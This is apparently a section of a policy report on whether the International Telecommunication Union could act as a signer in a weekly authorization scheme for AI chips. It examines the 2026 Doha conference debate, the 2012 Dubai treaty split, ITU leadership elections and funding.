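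The ban is more important than the name. It would have left most of the ITU's technical standards alone but probably ended the governance course and the ITU's part in the UN working group on AI. It might also have forced the ITU out of the joint secretariat. That would have been awkward, since largely the same governments that make up the ITU had approved this work in New York.

Rutkowski argues for keeping Resolution 214. He describes the 2022 text as a global consensus about what the ITU was doing on AI and what members expected and worried about, and notes that it combined the North American and European drafts. The United States therefore cannot easily present it as something other countries imposed. But the consensus covered a modest program of telecommunications work, and an American negotiator could reply that the ITU has since gone beyond it.

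The proposal also resembles the European draft of 2022 more than the dispute might suggest. The Europeans wanted to record that many ethical questions lay outside the ITU's mandate. The United States held a similar view but wanted a prohibition, which is much stricter because the ITU could then not do such work even when another UN body asked for help.

### Why the United States objects

American officials had explained their broader reasoning earlier in the year. On February 12, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of the scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to AP (2026).

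Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States meant to accelerate innovation and would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. It would still work, she said, with "like-minded nations" that shared its values.

Lovelace also complained that the choice of panel members had not been transparent. AP reported that the ITU was one of three UN bodies that had reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates, so nine months before Doha it was already involved in a process that the United States distrusted. This is a problem for a possible signer, because each task the ITU accepts in the UN's AI work may make it look more experienced to most members but less neutral to the United States, which has the most chips.

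The United States does not want to weaken the ITU in general. In February, a senior US official promised to fight any attempt to turn it into an internet regulator but supported re-electing its American Secretary-General (Convergencialatina, *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator*, 2026). The Doha proposal fits this approach. The United States wanted to leave the ITU's Constitution unchanged and steer the organization through resolutions, and this was a resolution it could try to narrow.

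### The other five proposals

The other five proposals came from the African group, CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China together with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls all five modest. The proposers' earlier positions give some idea of what they wanted from the ITU, though those positions may have changed since.

**African group and Arab States.** Egypt, which belongs to both regions, had promoted technical assistance and training at the Baku conference. This help is the most useful thing the ITU offers countries with few AI chips and few specialists. Those countries have reason to protect it, and an American ban on governance work could have removed part of the training.

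The European group had been careful about the ITU's limits in 2022, but its members strongly support AI regulation at home, and many voted for the scientific panel. They could plausibly agree with the United States that the ITU should not regulate AI and still oppose banning it from helping other UN bodies that discuss regulation.

China and India had both worked on the Asia-Pacific proposal for standards on AI safety. Australia belongs to the same regional group but submitted its own document in Doha, so the region had at least two positions on the resolution. A country can favor common technical standards because its companies help write them, so China's interest in safety standards doesn't show that it would accept an international switch on its own chips.

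The argument in Doha was about whether the ITU may teach, advise and organize meetings on AI governance. None of the earlier positions involves a power to stop anything.

### What Doha adopted

The conference ended on November 27, and 158 of the 179 states that attended signed its Final Acts, the official record of what it adopted. According to CircleID, the ITU announced that governments had agreed to advance international AI standards. The priorities include technical expertise in developing countries and standards for security and interoperability (the ability of systems from different makers to work together).

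The final wording of Resolution 214 is not public. The ITU posted provisional Final Acts on the closing day, but only authorized users can read them. The priorities it announced do not show whether the proposed American ban was adopted, because the ban targeted governance, regulation and ethics and would have allowed technical standards and most training.

The full ban probably failed. The African, Arab and European groups had all asked for something milder, and together they have about 110 members, well above the 90 votes needed for a majority at full turnout. Members also often reject new language at these conferences. Global Partners Digital reported that in 2022 they rejected several additions on cybersecurity and even some apparently harmless wording on gender. A compromise with a firmer reminder to stay within the mandate seems more likely, and the United States could have accepted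 it as a partial success.

### How far this is from holding a key

If the old limits survived in Doha, the ITU has no mandate to hold a key, but nothing specifically forbids it from helping governments design a signing scheme. If the American ban passed, even that help would be difficult, because a weekly authorization is a form of AI regulation. Either way, the resolution will normally stay unchanged until the next Plenipotentiary Conference in 2030, and a later conference would have to do more than add a sentence to it to let the ITU hold a key.

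The distance is easiest to see by comparing what the ITU may do now with what a signer needs.

| What a signer needs | What the 2022 to 2025 resolutions provide |
|---|---|
| Authority over chips in data centers | Work on AI related to telecommunications |
| Power to refuse a signature | Studies, standards, training and advice |
| Grounds for calling a pause | A reference to "opportunities and challenges" |
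| Members who can give instructions within a week | An annual report to the Council |

The ITU could do at most some of the preparatory work under its 2022 to 2025 resolutions. A study group on AI security might write a standard for the format of a signed authorization. The ITU is already developing standards on trust and identity for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. But a standard for signed authorizations would be useful to any signer, and writing it would give the ITU no special claim to sign them.

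### Whether a crisis could change the American position

Within four years, the United States went from co-writing Resolution 214 to asking for a ban on much of the ITU's AI work that followed. A later administration could reverse that position just as quickly, and a serious AI accident might persuade even the present one that a pause is necessary.

On September 21, the UN scientific panel completed a brief on the risk of losing human control of AI, based on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next day, with the brief in hand, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in a speech to the General Assembly. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that Trump spoke less than an hour later and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Trump compared people who warn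 about AI to those who had warned about global warming.

This is limited evidence of how a president would respond to a real emergency. The brief described the chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm as slight, and a president can dismiss a slight risk much more easily than a disaster that voters have seen. Still, the brief came from a panel that the United States had voted against, which may have made it easier to dismiss. A president would probably treat an ITU warning with the same suspicion.

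A larger obstacle is that a crisis could make a pause more attractive to Americans without changing their views about the ITU. Lovelace objected in February to giving authority to bodies that rivals could influence. After a disaster, China and Russia would still have votes at the ITU, and the United States would still have only one. If anything, an American government that had just agreed to stop its own chips would worry more about who could keep them off.

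The United States could also deal with China directly, as in Plan A, or work with allies. If it wanted the UN's approval, it could go to the Security Council, where it has a veto and which took up AI controls the day after Trump's speech. Each of these options would give it more control than a vote among the ITU's 194 members.

The ITU's best chance of holding a key may be a deal in which the United States and China hold two others and want a third signer that neither controls. Both countries are ITU members and have worked with its standards for decades. They would probably insist on strict conditions for withholding the third signature. If the ITU could refuse only when both governments agreed, its key would add nothing to theirs. But letting it refuse on its own judgment would require the United States to accept the kind of international authority it rejected in February and again in September.

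A crisis in 2028 might persuade Washington to build the system for the next emergency, but the ITU could not sign anything during the 2028 crisis itself, because Ansari's estimates rule out a working switch before late 2031.

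## The 2012 Dubai treaty and the dispute over governing the internet

In December 2012, 151 of the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty on international telecommunication services. A majority approved a new text, but the United States, Japan and most of Europe refused to sign it. The two groups have worked under different versions of the treaty since then. A requirement that the ITU sign a weekly authorization for AI chips could easily fail in the same way, with most members in favor and the countries that own the chips refusing to take part.

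The dispute in Dubai was mostly over who should control the internet. Companies, engineers, civil society and governments run its shared systems together under what is known as the multistakeholder model. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more control. The ITU was the obvious place to seek it because only member states can vote there, and each has one vote.

### A treaty for telephone monopolies

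Pepper and Sharp, of the network equipment company Cisco, wrote one of the fullest accounts of the conference. The old International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) dated from 1988, when governments merged separate treaties on telegraphs and telephones. At the time, most international carriers were still monopolies, usually state-owned, and hardly any internet traffic crossed borders.

The 1988 treaty set out how carriers paid each other for international calls. The caller's carrier paid the carrier at the other end, at a rate the two countries had agreed. Rich countries made more calls to poor ones than they received, and the rates were often far above cost, so the system subsidized developing countries. In 1997 the US telecommunications regulator opted out of the system, and many other countries followed. Cheap calls over the internet further reduced developing countries' income from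 international calls.

Another article of the treaty let carriers make special arrangements outside its rules. The physical connections that carried the early international internet depended on these arrangements. The internet therefore grew with almost no treaty obligations, while many developing countries were losing revenue the treaty had once brought them.

### What each side wanted

Governments submitted 1,275 proposals. The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had said that the conference was not about the internet, but delegates had to consider whatever members proposed. Some governments wanted the treaty to define the internet and recognize each state's right to regulate its "national segment". Others wanted to let network operators charge online services for better delivery. At the end of the first week, Russia, China, Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates,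 Iraq and Sudan announced a joint draft that would have given states the right to manage the internet's names and addresses.

These governments had real grievances. In 2012 the United States was still the only government that supervised the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. American companies also sold services over networks in countries whose telephone income was shrinking. Some African states complained that spam took up a large share of their international bandwidth.

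DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that the United States and other countries refused to back the new rules because they feared censorship. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 wrote in a piece published by IFEX (2012) that many people saw the treaty as an attempt by the ITU and its members to take over the internet. That suspicion was reasonable because several sponsors of the joint draft already censored the internet heavily at home.

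The ITU Constitution already lets governments cut off communications they consider dangerous, so they did not need a new treaty to censor their own citizens. The larger risk was probably that a treaty would make such controls look respectable and give governments a claim over the internet names and addresses that the whole world shares.

### Security, spam and the internet resolution

The opponents mostly won the argument over the treaty's wording. The treaty itself, printed in the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications (Dubai, 2012)* (2012), does not mention the internet, domain names or cybersecurity.

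Several governments had wanted the treaty to cover "information security", which can include what people read and write. Article 5A instead commits members to "individually and collectively endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks. Pepper and Sharp considered this a great improvement, though they expected the word "collectively" to encourage more talks among governments alone.

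The spam article was harder to settle. Article 5B encourages members to take "necessary measures" against "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", but it doesn't define the term or make an exception for tsunami warnings sent in bulk. Some countries objected that spam is a question of content, and that a duty to block it could justify filtering other messages. To reassure them, the delegates added a sentence to Article 1 excluding content from the treaty. Pepper and Sharp found it unclear how a government could follow both provisions. It could perhaps block senders based on their behavior rather than what they write, but a government that wanted an excuse to read messages could find one in Article 5B.

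A separate, nonbinding resolution, proposed by Russia, covers the internet. It states that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". It also instructs the Secretary-General to help develop the multistakeholder model as described in paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, a document from a 2005 UN summit. That paragraph reserves internet policy for governments and intergovernmental organizations. Several countries unsuccessfully asked for a balancing reference to paragraph 55, which recognizes that the existing arrangements have worked.

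Russia then attached a declaration to its signature, saying that it regards the internet as telecommunication infrastructure and reserves the right to make public policy for it, including international policy. This gave the opponents some reason to think that removing the word "internet" from the treaty had not settled the dispute.

Still, even critics thought the result was much milder than the proposals. Access Now, a digital rights group, concluded in its *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) that the proposals most threatening to an open internet had failed, although some adopted provisions could help legitimize more government control.

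### The vote on access

The conference broke down over one sentence in the preamble. On the second-to-last night, delegates were discussing a commitment to apply the treaty in a way that respects human rights. Sudan and Cuba had proposed that states have a right to reach internet websites, which grew into a demand that the treaty recognize every state's right of access to international telecommunication services. The two countries were objecting to sanctions, which had led American and European companies to deny them some services.

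The opponents replied that "human rights are for individuals, not for States", as one delegation put it, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International Telecommunication Regulations*. A state's right of access does not help a citizen whose own government blocks a website. It was also unclear whose services a state could claim access to, and the opponents had no time to consult their capitals about what the sentence would require of them.

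Touré and the conference chair, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, both tried to talk the supporters out of it. Iran then raised a point of order and called for a vote, which the supporters won 77 to 33. Al-Ghanim declared the whole treaty approved. The United States announced that it would not sign, and the United Kingdom, Sweden and others did the same.

Pepper and Sharp call this the only official vote of the conference, whereas Access Now reported several. Access Now may have counted an earlier show of support for the internet resolution, which Al-Ghanim said was not a vote. In both accounts, the conference failed to reach consensus, the ITU's usual way of deciding.

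According to Pepper and Sharp, the access sentence did more than any other disagreement to split the conference, and many countries that refused to sign might have signed without it. Both worked for Cisco, and their industry wanted the treaty kept away from the internet, but this claim runs against that interest because it implies that most of the text was tolerable. The majority got the sentence, which was vague, but much of the developed world did not accept the treaty.

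### Checking the count of 89 to 55

The ITU's record of the conference lists 151 states attending and 89 signatures, but no number of refusals. A count of 55 refusals would leave seven states unaccounted for.

The country list in Pepper and Sharp's article explains the gap, because it includes 49 other members that either did not attend or were not eligible to sign. Together with the 144, they make up the ITU's full membership at the time, 193. Since 42 members were absent, the other seven must have attended without being able to sign, perhaps because they owed dues or lacked the right credentials. The familiar figure of 89 to 55 is therefore right for the countries that could have signed on the day.

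Touré said in his closing speech that "a clear majority of Member States" had signed. The signers made up 59 percent of the states present but only 46 percent of the ITU's members. He also said that they represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without internet access. This is a fair point in their favor, and whether they were a majority depends on whether one counts states, people or networks.

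### Two versions of one treaty

The new ITRs came into force on January 1, 2015, but only for states that accepted them. The others kept the 1988 version. Under the usual rule for successive treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two states follow the latest version that both have accepted.

| Pair of states | Version that applies between them |
|---|---|
| Both accepted the 2012 treaty | 2012 |
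| Only one accepted it | 1988 |
| Neither accepted it | 1988 |

Russia therefore has to apply the 1988 rules with the United States, even though it signed the new ones. Some other governments that signed in Dubai still needed approval at home before the new rules bound them.

The split has caused little trouble. The ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes two regional surveys with opposite results. One found no telecommunications operator that used the ITRs and no problem caused by having two versions. The other, apparently by the Russia-centered RCC, found operators citing the ITRs in contracts and governments citing them in agreements with each other. Both surveys came from members with a position to defend, so neither is strong evidence about the rest of the world. But private contracts had largely replaced the old payment system long before 2012, so a country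 lost little by refusing the new treaty.

### ICANN after American oversight

In 2016 the United States removed one of the best arguments against the existing system by letting its contract with ICANN expire and passing oversight to a global community of companies, technical experts, governments and other users. ICANN was founded in 1998, after the United States declined to support a 1997 memorandum on domain names that involved the ITU.

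The terms of the handover matter for an authorization key because the United States was willing to give up formal control over an important piece of world infrastructure, but not to a body where other governments could outvote it. When the US government announced the plan in 2014, it ruled out any replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organization, which excluded the ITU.

The change left some reasons for complaint. ICANN is still a California corporation subject to American law, and a government that dislikes one of its policies cannot overrule it by winning a majority at the UN. Defenders of the multistakeholder model regard this as a strength, but a government under American sanctions may see little difference from the old arrangement.

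### Huawei's "New IP"

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, backed by China's industry ministry and two state-owned carriers, asked the ITU's standards arm to begin work on a replacement for the Internet Protocol, the basic rules for moving data between networks. Huawei called the replacement New IP and argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee fast enough delivery for uses such as remote surgery, and that future networks, including satellites, would need a more flexible design with security built in.

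Western governments and internet engineers objected that the current protocols could be extended to meet these needs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body that anyone can join, was already responsible for those protocols, so the ITU would duplicate its work and might split the internet into networks that could not easily communicate. Critics also feared that the design would make it easier for a government to identify users and cut them off from inside the network. New IP never became an ITU standard.

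Huawei's technical complaint had some basis, since the internet does not guarantee that data will arrive on time. But critics were suspicious of its decision to go to the ITU, because governments have far more influence there than at the IETF. An ITU signature on AI chips would face a stronger form of this objection, because the whole purpose of the weekly signature is to make it possible to stop the machines, while Huawei could deny that its protocol was meant for cutting people off.

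Internet governance was still in dispute before the Doha conference. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed "alternative network models" that would centralize control over routing and addresses in the ITU. The Internet Society is a nonprofit that supports the IETF and gets much of its money from the .org domain, so it has both expertise and a stake in the present system.

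### Ten years of reviewing the ITRs

Delegates in Dubai also asked the ITU to consider revising the ITRs regularly, for example every eight years. That would have meant another treaty conference around 2020, but none took place. Instead, under a standing instruction called Resolution 146, the Council set up three successive expert groups, which held 16 meetings between 2017 and January 2026.

The last group ended where it began. Some members wanted one treaty for everybody, revised to cover matters such as AI, satellite internet, spam and taxation. Others thought a treaty too rigid for fast-changing technology. The ITU report lists four ways forward:

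- stop discussing the ITRs;
- stop until members agree on how to proceed;
- convene another expert group;
- hold a new treaty conference to revise or abolish them.

The group did not agree on any of these. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) calls three of them, including the new conference, "recommendations", which overstates the support for a conference.

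One participant, listed only as Hill, did try to add limits on AI to the treaty. Hill proposed requiring governments to ensure that AI systems never have full autonomous control of critical systems in the international telecommunication network. Hill also sent the final meeting a "Call for AI Red Lines". No one else is listed as a sponsor of either document, and the proposed treaty text would not cover data centers that train AI models. The treaty proposal is still a rare attempt within the ITU to set a binding limit on AI, though it got no further than an annex.

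The RCC went further in the same annex. It accused some countries of writing closed technology agreements among themselves while blocking new rules at the ITU, leaving developing countries with neither. It argued that the blocking countries' lack of interest "should not be an obstacle for the majority", and that states that wanted a new treaty should write one while those that preferred the 1988 version could keep it.

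This proposal is fair for telecommunications, because countries that find the rules useful could have them and the others would lose nothing. Adopting it would also mean accepting that the Dubai split will last, at least for a while.

### The 2026 proposals

African governments kept pressing for revision. Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa asked the Council in April to take up the review and revision of the ITRs, according to an ITU document list. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that a group of African countries proposed an amendment to Resolution 146 on November 7, two days before the Doha conference opened. The amendment concerned how the ITU reviews the treaty and would not itself have changed any internet rules.

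According to CircleID, some member governments proposed reopening treaty negotiations, while others proposed ending the review process altogether. The Internet Society opposed a new conference because one could revive the split of 2012 and lead to treaty rules on matters that technical bodies already handle. As an ITU observer, the Society could lobby delegations but not vote.

The outcome on Resolution 146, like the outcome on AI, is not public. Members probably did not call a new treaty conference, because the ITU would likely have included such a large decision in its closing announcement. Another round of review, or a pause, seems more likely.

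### Whether the fight is fading

In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026), Fiona Alexander argues that open battles over the internet between democracies and Russia and China "appear to be fading", that the United States has broadly prevailed, and that the end of its ICANN contract was the breakthrough. Alexander was the senior US career official who managed that transition, so she is unusually well informed but is also judging the results of her own work.

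Good evidence supports her view. ICANN has joined the ITU's development arm as a non-voting member and works with it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, where governments and other groups discuss internet policy. Even the RCC's 2026 statement does not mention ICANN or American control, though in 2012 these would probably have been among the RCC's first complaints.

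The 2026 proposals fit her view less well. CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* lists several besides those on Resolution 146. China proposed changes to the ITU's resolution on multilingual domain names, and Arab and Asia-Pacific members each wanted to amend the one on IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Many such proposals are harmless, and their titles do not show whether China wanted more government control or less. But CircleID also lists proposals on internet identifiers and on what networks pay each other, two of the subjects that divided the Dubai conference.

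The ITU's 2024 standards assembly was similar. The DNS Research Federation was pleased with the results on the internet resolutions but called them "hard-won", because supporters of an open internet had to push back against several "objectionable proposals". In February 2026 the United States promised to keep the ITU from becoming an internet regulator, which also suggests that Washington did not consider the dispute settled.

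Alexander seems right that the United States and its allies keep winning, and that the arguments are less bitter than in 2012. But she published on November 20, a week before the Doha conference ended. Some states have demanded treaty rules for fourteen years without success, and the dispute still seems unresolved. They could renew the demand whenever they thought they had the votes, and an ITU role in stopping AI chips would give them a very good opportunity to do so.

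### What a refusal would do to a pause

The Dubai split was tolerable because telephone networks work well under two sets of rules, but a pause in AI would not. If the United States stayed out of the weekly signature, and if it has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, as Pilz and colleagues' data suggest, all other countries together could stop only about 25 percent, far below the 90 to 99 percent that Buterin wants. If only China stayed out, its 15 percent would keep running and the other countries could cut at most about 85 percent, also short of Buterin's target.

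The RCC's solution, in which willing states go ahead and the rest keep the old rules, would not work for AI chips, because the willing states would halt their own industries while their rivals continued. Few governments would stay in the scheme for long, and China, which signed the Dubai treaty, would have little reason to join without the United States.

The refusal would also come earlier than it did in Dubai, before any manufacturer installed the lock, because countries would have no earlier system to return to once it was installed. After Dubai, they could still use the 1988 treaty. A majority at the ITU could not prevent the refusal, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member.

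Persuading the United States and China to accept the ITU would therefore matter much more than winning votes there, and the Dubai conference shows how easily a vote can undo such persuasion. The delegates spent almost two weeks removing what the countries that refused to sign disliked most, then lost many of the signatures they had been working for because of one sentence that was added late and forced through. Negotiators who wanted the ITU to hold a key would do better to require consensus on the treaty that sets up the scheme and to allow no additions by majority vote on the final night.

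Some of the Dubai majority might also hesitate. A pause in issuing a signature common to all chips could not single out Cuba or Sudan as sanctions did, but it would still interrupt the foreign services that these states had claimed a right to access.

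## Leadership elections and funding

If the ITU's members delegated the weekly signature to the Secretary-General, it would matter who held that office and who funded it. Governments nominate and campaign for every candidate and supply most of the ITU's money, which gives them two ways to put pressure on a signer.

### How members choose the five top officials

Most UN agencies elect only their head, but ITU members elect five officials: the Secretary-General, a deputy, and the directors of the three bureaus for radio, standards and development. Each serves a four-year term and may hold the same post for at most two terms, but can then run for a different one. Houlin Zhao of China spent eight years as director of the standardization bureau, eight as deputy and eight as Secretary-General.

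The Plenipotentiary Conference elects ITU's leaders by secret ballot, and nobody may enter or leave the room during the voting. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win. According to ITU's *The election process explained* (2025), if nobody wins in three ballots, the two leading candidates go to a fourth, and the older one wins if they tie.

According to ITU's *Elections*, a government department or a country's mission in Geneva must submit each candidate's name; individuals cannot nominate themselves. For example, in the letter included in ITU's *副秘书长职位候选人* (2025), Brazil's mission proposed Carlos Baigorri, the head of Brazil's telecommunications regulator, for deputy secretary-general and announced that Brazil was running for a seat on the Council.

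Governments also celebrate election wins as national achievements. After Bahrain's Adel Darwish was elected Deputy Secretary-General in 2026, a Bahraini official said in Akhbar Al-Khaleej's *الوكيل المساعد للاتصالات* (2026) that the victory reflected the country's investment in national talent. Two weeks later, Prince Salman received Darwish, according to Gulf Daily News' *HRH Prince Salman meets newly elected Deputy Secretary-General of ITU* (2026).

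The ITU Constitution bars elected officials from taking instructions from governments and requires governments not to try to influence them. The secret ballot helps a little, because winners cannot know for certain which governments voted for them. But the Constitution names no penalty for breaking these rules, and an official who hopes for another post will need a government to nominate them.

### Houlin Zhao and Huawei

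Zhao is the main example critics give of an ITU head who favored his home country. Members elected him in 2014 and 2018, both times unopposed.

| Year | Winner | Votes for the winner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Houlin Zhao, China | 152 of 156 | None |
| 2018 | Houlin Zhao, China | 176 of 178 | None |
| 2022 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | 139 of 172 | Rashid Ismailov, Russia (25) |
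| 2026 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | 164 of 173 | None |

In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei's equipment out of their new mobile networks because China might use it for spying. Zhao told reporters in Geneva that nobody had produced proof, that politics and trade seemed to be behind the accusations, and that it was unfair to blacklist the company without evidence. American critics saw this as a UN official defending a Chinese company. They also objected to his support for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program.

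Zhao's position on Huawei was common in 2019. Most European governments still allowed the company's equipment, and the United States had not published evidence that Huawei had spied through it. An official from Sweden or Brazil could have made the same remarks. But Zhao did not need to comment on one company's dispute with one government, and it is hard to imagine him defending an American supplier that China had banned.

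He made the remarks five months after his re-election, so the 176 votes he received don't show that members approved of what he said about Huawei. Because of the two-term limit, he could not run for Secretary-General again, and neither can any other Secretary-General in a second term.

Houlin Zhao also had limited influence over whether Huawei's New IP proposal became a standard. It reached the ITU during his second term as Secretary-General, but members decide on standards, and enough of them opposed it to prevent its adoption. A Secretary-General with an authorization key could stop the chips without the members' agreement.

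### The 2022 contest

The 2022 election was the only contested race for Secretary-General in this period. Bogdan-Martin, who had run the ITU's development bureau since winning that post in 2018, faced Ismailov, a former Russian deputy communications minister. Reuters' *U.S. candidate beats Russian to head U.N. tech agency* (2022) described the vote as a test of how many countries still sided with Moscow seven months after it invaded Ukraine.

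6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* listed digital inclusion and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, among Bogdan-Martin's priorities, and a "human-centric" internet as Ismailov's. Delegates would have learned little from these slogans. Their governments' aims differed more, since Russia had been trying for years to give the ITU more control over the internet.

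Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25. People in the industry had expected her to win, but not by such a large margin, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). She became the first woman to lead the ITU and the first American to do so since 1965.

Many governments would probably have rejected any Russian candidate that year because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the result is hard to read as a vote for the American view of the internet. Eight years earlier, nearly all of them had accepted a Chinese candidate, whose government broadly agreed with Russia about the internet.

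### Doha 2026

Bogdan-Martin was the only candidate for Secretary-General in Doha. She received 164 of 173 votes, and Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) gave the required majority as 83, just over half of 164, so the other nine ballots must have been blank or invalid. Her second term runs from January 1, 2027 to the end of 2030.

The race for deputy was much closer. The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026) reported that it was undecided after the first day's voting, and the figures in TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026) imply that it took a fourth ballot. Baigorri had 56 votes and Darwish 54 in each of the first two ballots. In the third, Baigorri fell to 51, behind Darwish and Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas, and was eliminated. Darwish won the final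 round with 90 of 177 votes.

If all 177 ballots were valid, Bereaux received 87 and would have won if two delegations had switched to him. He had probably led the third ballot with about 72 votes. Most of Baigorri's supporters then seem to have chosen Bahrain's candidate over another from the Americas, so regional loyalty does not predict these elections very reliably.

If the ITU held a key for authorizing AI chips, the election of its Deputy Secretary-General would matter because the deputy takes over if the Secretary-General's post falls vacant. The votes of two delegations could therefore decide who controls the key after a vacancy.

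Incumbents can also lose. Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe lost the development bureau to Nele Leosk of Estonia, in what Alexander calls "a stunning upset". Zavazava had needed three rounds to win the post in 2022, according to ITU results. Seizo Onoe of Japan kept the standardization bureau, and Eric Fournier of France won the radio bureau.

Alexander writes that the elections left democratic nations in control of the ITU's leadership. This is true of four of the five posts. The fifth went to a candidate from Bahrain, a monarchy that is a close American partner and hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Beijing may see an American ally or partner in every office. The new team includes nobody from Africa, which has more than a quarter of the ITU's members.

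### Seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board

Africa is better represented on the Council, which would probably instruct a signer between conferences. It has 13 of the 48 seats. allAfrica's *Tanzania Re-Elected to Global Telecoms Governing Body* (2026) reported that Tanzania kept one of them with 131 votes. Asia and Australasia also have 13, so the two regions together hold 26, one more than the 25 needed for a majority. The Americas have nine seats, Western Europe eight, and Eastern Europe and northern Asia five.

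The seats are allocated by region, but all members vote on who fills them. The United States and China both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. India kept its Council seat, according to IANS's *India re-elected to ITU Council at Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha* (2026). Azerbaijan won seats on both bodies, according to ANS Press' *Ölkəmiz yenə Telekommunikasiya İttifaqı Şurasına seçilib* (2026). Russia won a seat on neither, which Alexander attributes to the invasion of Ukraine.

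Russia still has a role in the ITU. RCC's *WTDC-25 Appoints Russian Experts to Key ITU-D Leadership Posts* (2025) reports that the development conference appointed three Russian experts to lead working bodies in November 2025, although some members had objected to Russian candidates since 2022. These posts are technical and give Russia no vote on the Council.

Russia's defeat would worry any government thinking of letting the ITU hold a key. Russia is a large country with a long history in the organization, yet it lost its Council seat because other members disapproved of its conduct in an unrelated matter. The same could happen to China after a war over Taiwan, or to the United States after a quarrel with most of the UN. A country could then have chips under the ITU's key but no seat on the Council that instructs the signer. A treaty could prevent this by guaranteeing the main chip-owning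 states a seat on whatever body instructs the signer.

### Who pays for the ITU

Each government chooses how many contribution units to pay, from a sixteenth of a unit for the poorest countries to 40 or more. One unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs a year. The United States and Japan have been the largest payers in recent years, with 30 units each, or about 9.5 million francs. A country that pays a sixteenth of a unit contributes just under 20,000 francs and has an equal vote.

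Companies and other non-government members pay in smaller units, each worth a fifth of the government unit. Fees from states and these members make up about 80 percent of the regular budget, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026), which records the Council's discussions in May. Companies probably provide about a tenth of the budget, and governments most of the rest of that 80 percent. Other income includes charges for processing satellite applications, which some councillors consider unpredictable.

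The ITU has a modest funding shortfall. Planned spending for 2026 and 2027 exceeded expected income by 6 million francs, or 2 percent, which implies a budget of about 300 million over the two years. By May the secretariat had found half of the savings it needed by cutting travel and outside contracts. It hoped to find the rest through staffing changes and automation, including AI translation. Alexander credits Bogdan-Martin with a budget surplus, which is compatible with the shortfall because the 2025 accounts closed with savings and the gap is in the next budget.

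Members and companies owed the ITU 37.3 million francs at the end of 2025, about a quarter of its annual budget. The total was 6 percent lower than in 2018 but slightly higher than a year earlier. A company that does not pay can lose its membership.

The ITU makes some allowance for members in hardship. Ecuador asked to halve or quarter its contribution from 2028 because of an internal armed conflict, and councillors supported the request. The reduction would cost the ITU less than 60,000 francs a year, but several councillors wanted a time limit because some earlier exceptions dated back to 1967.

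### Whether the United States is leaving

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, about half of them part of the UN system. The ITU was not on the list, and the United States continued to take part in its work. In May an American councillor argued over details of the ITU's staff health insurance. In November the United States won both its seats, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, was re-elected secretary-general. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* called her bid a "US-sponsored candidacy".

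The US government evidently thinks the ITU is worth keeping. American satellite companies and the armed forces need internationally recognized radio frequencies, which no other organization provides. But the government may value the ITU precisely because it does useful technical work and stays out of what Washington considers politics. Giving the ITU a key to the world's AI chips would change how the government weighs membership, and the January order shows that this administration is willing to leave organizations it dislikes.

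### An official who follows the home government

Under the 3-of-3 rule, a future Secretary-General who secretly took instructions from their home government could only refuse to sign, which would stop everyone's chips, or keep signing when the ITU's instructions called for a halt.

How much this would help the home government depends on who holds the other two keys. If the United States already held one, it could stop the world's chips without the ITU, and a loyal American at the ITU would only let it shift the blame for doing so. The main damage would be the loss of the ITU as an independent check, because it would not call a pause that Washington opposed.

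A government without a key would gain far more from capturing the ITU. If the scheme had existed in 2022 and Ismailov had won the election, Russia might have gained the power to switch off American and Chinese data centers, with little computing power of its own to lose. A small country could gain the same power by getting its candidate elected or by pressuring one already in office.

If the United States and China held the other two keys under a 2-of-3 rule, a Secretary-General loyal to one of them would let that country overrule the other. Each would therefore have a strong reason to compete for the post.

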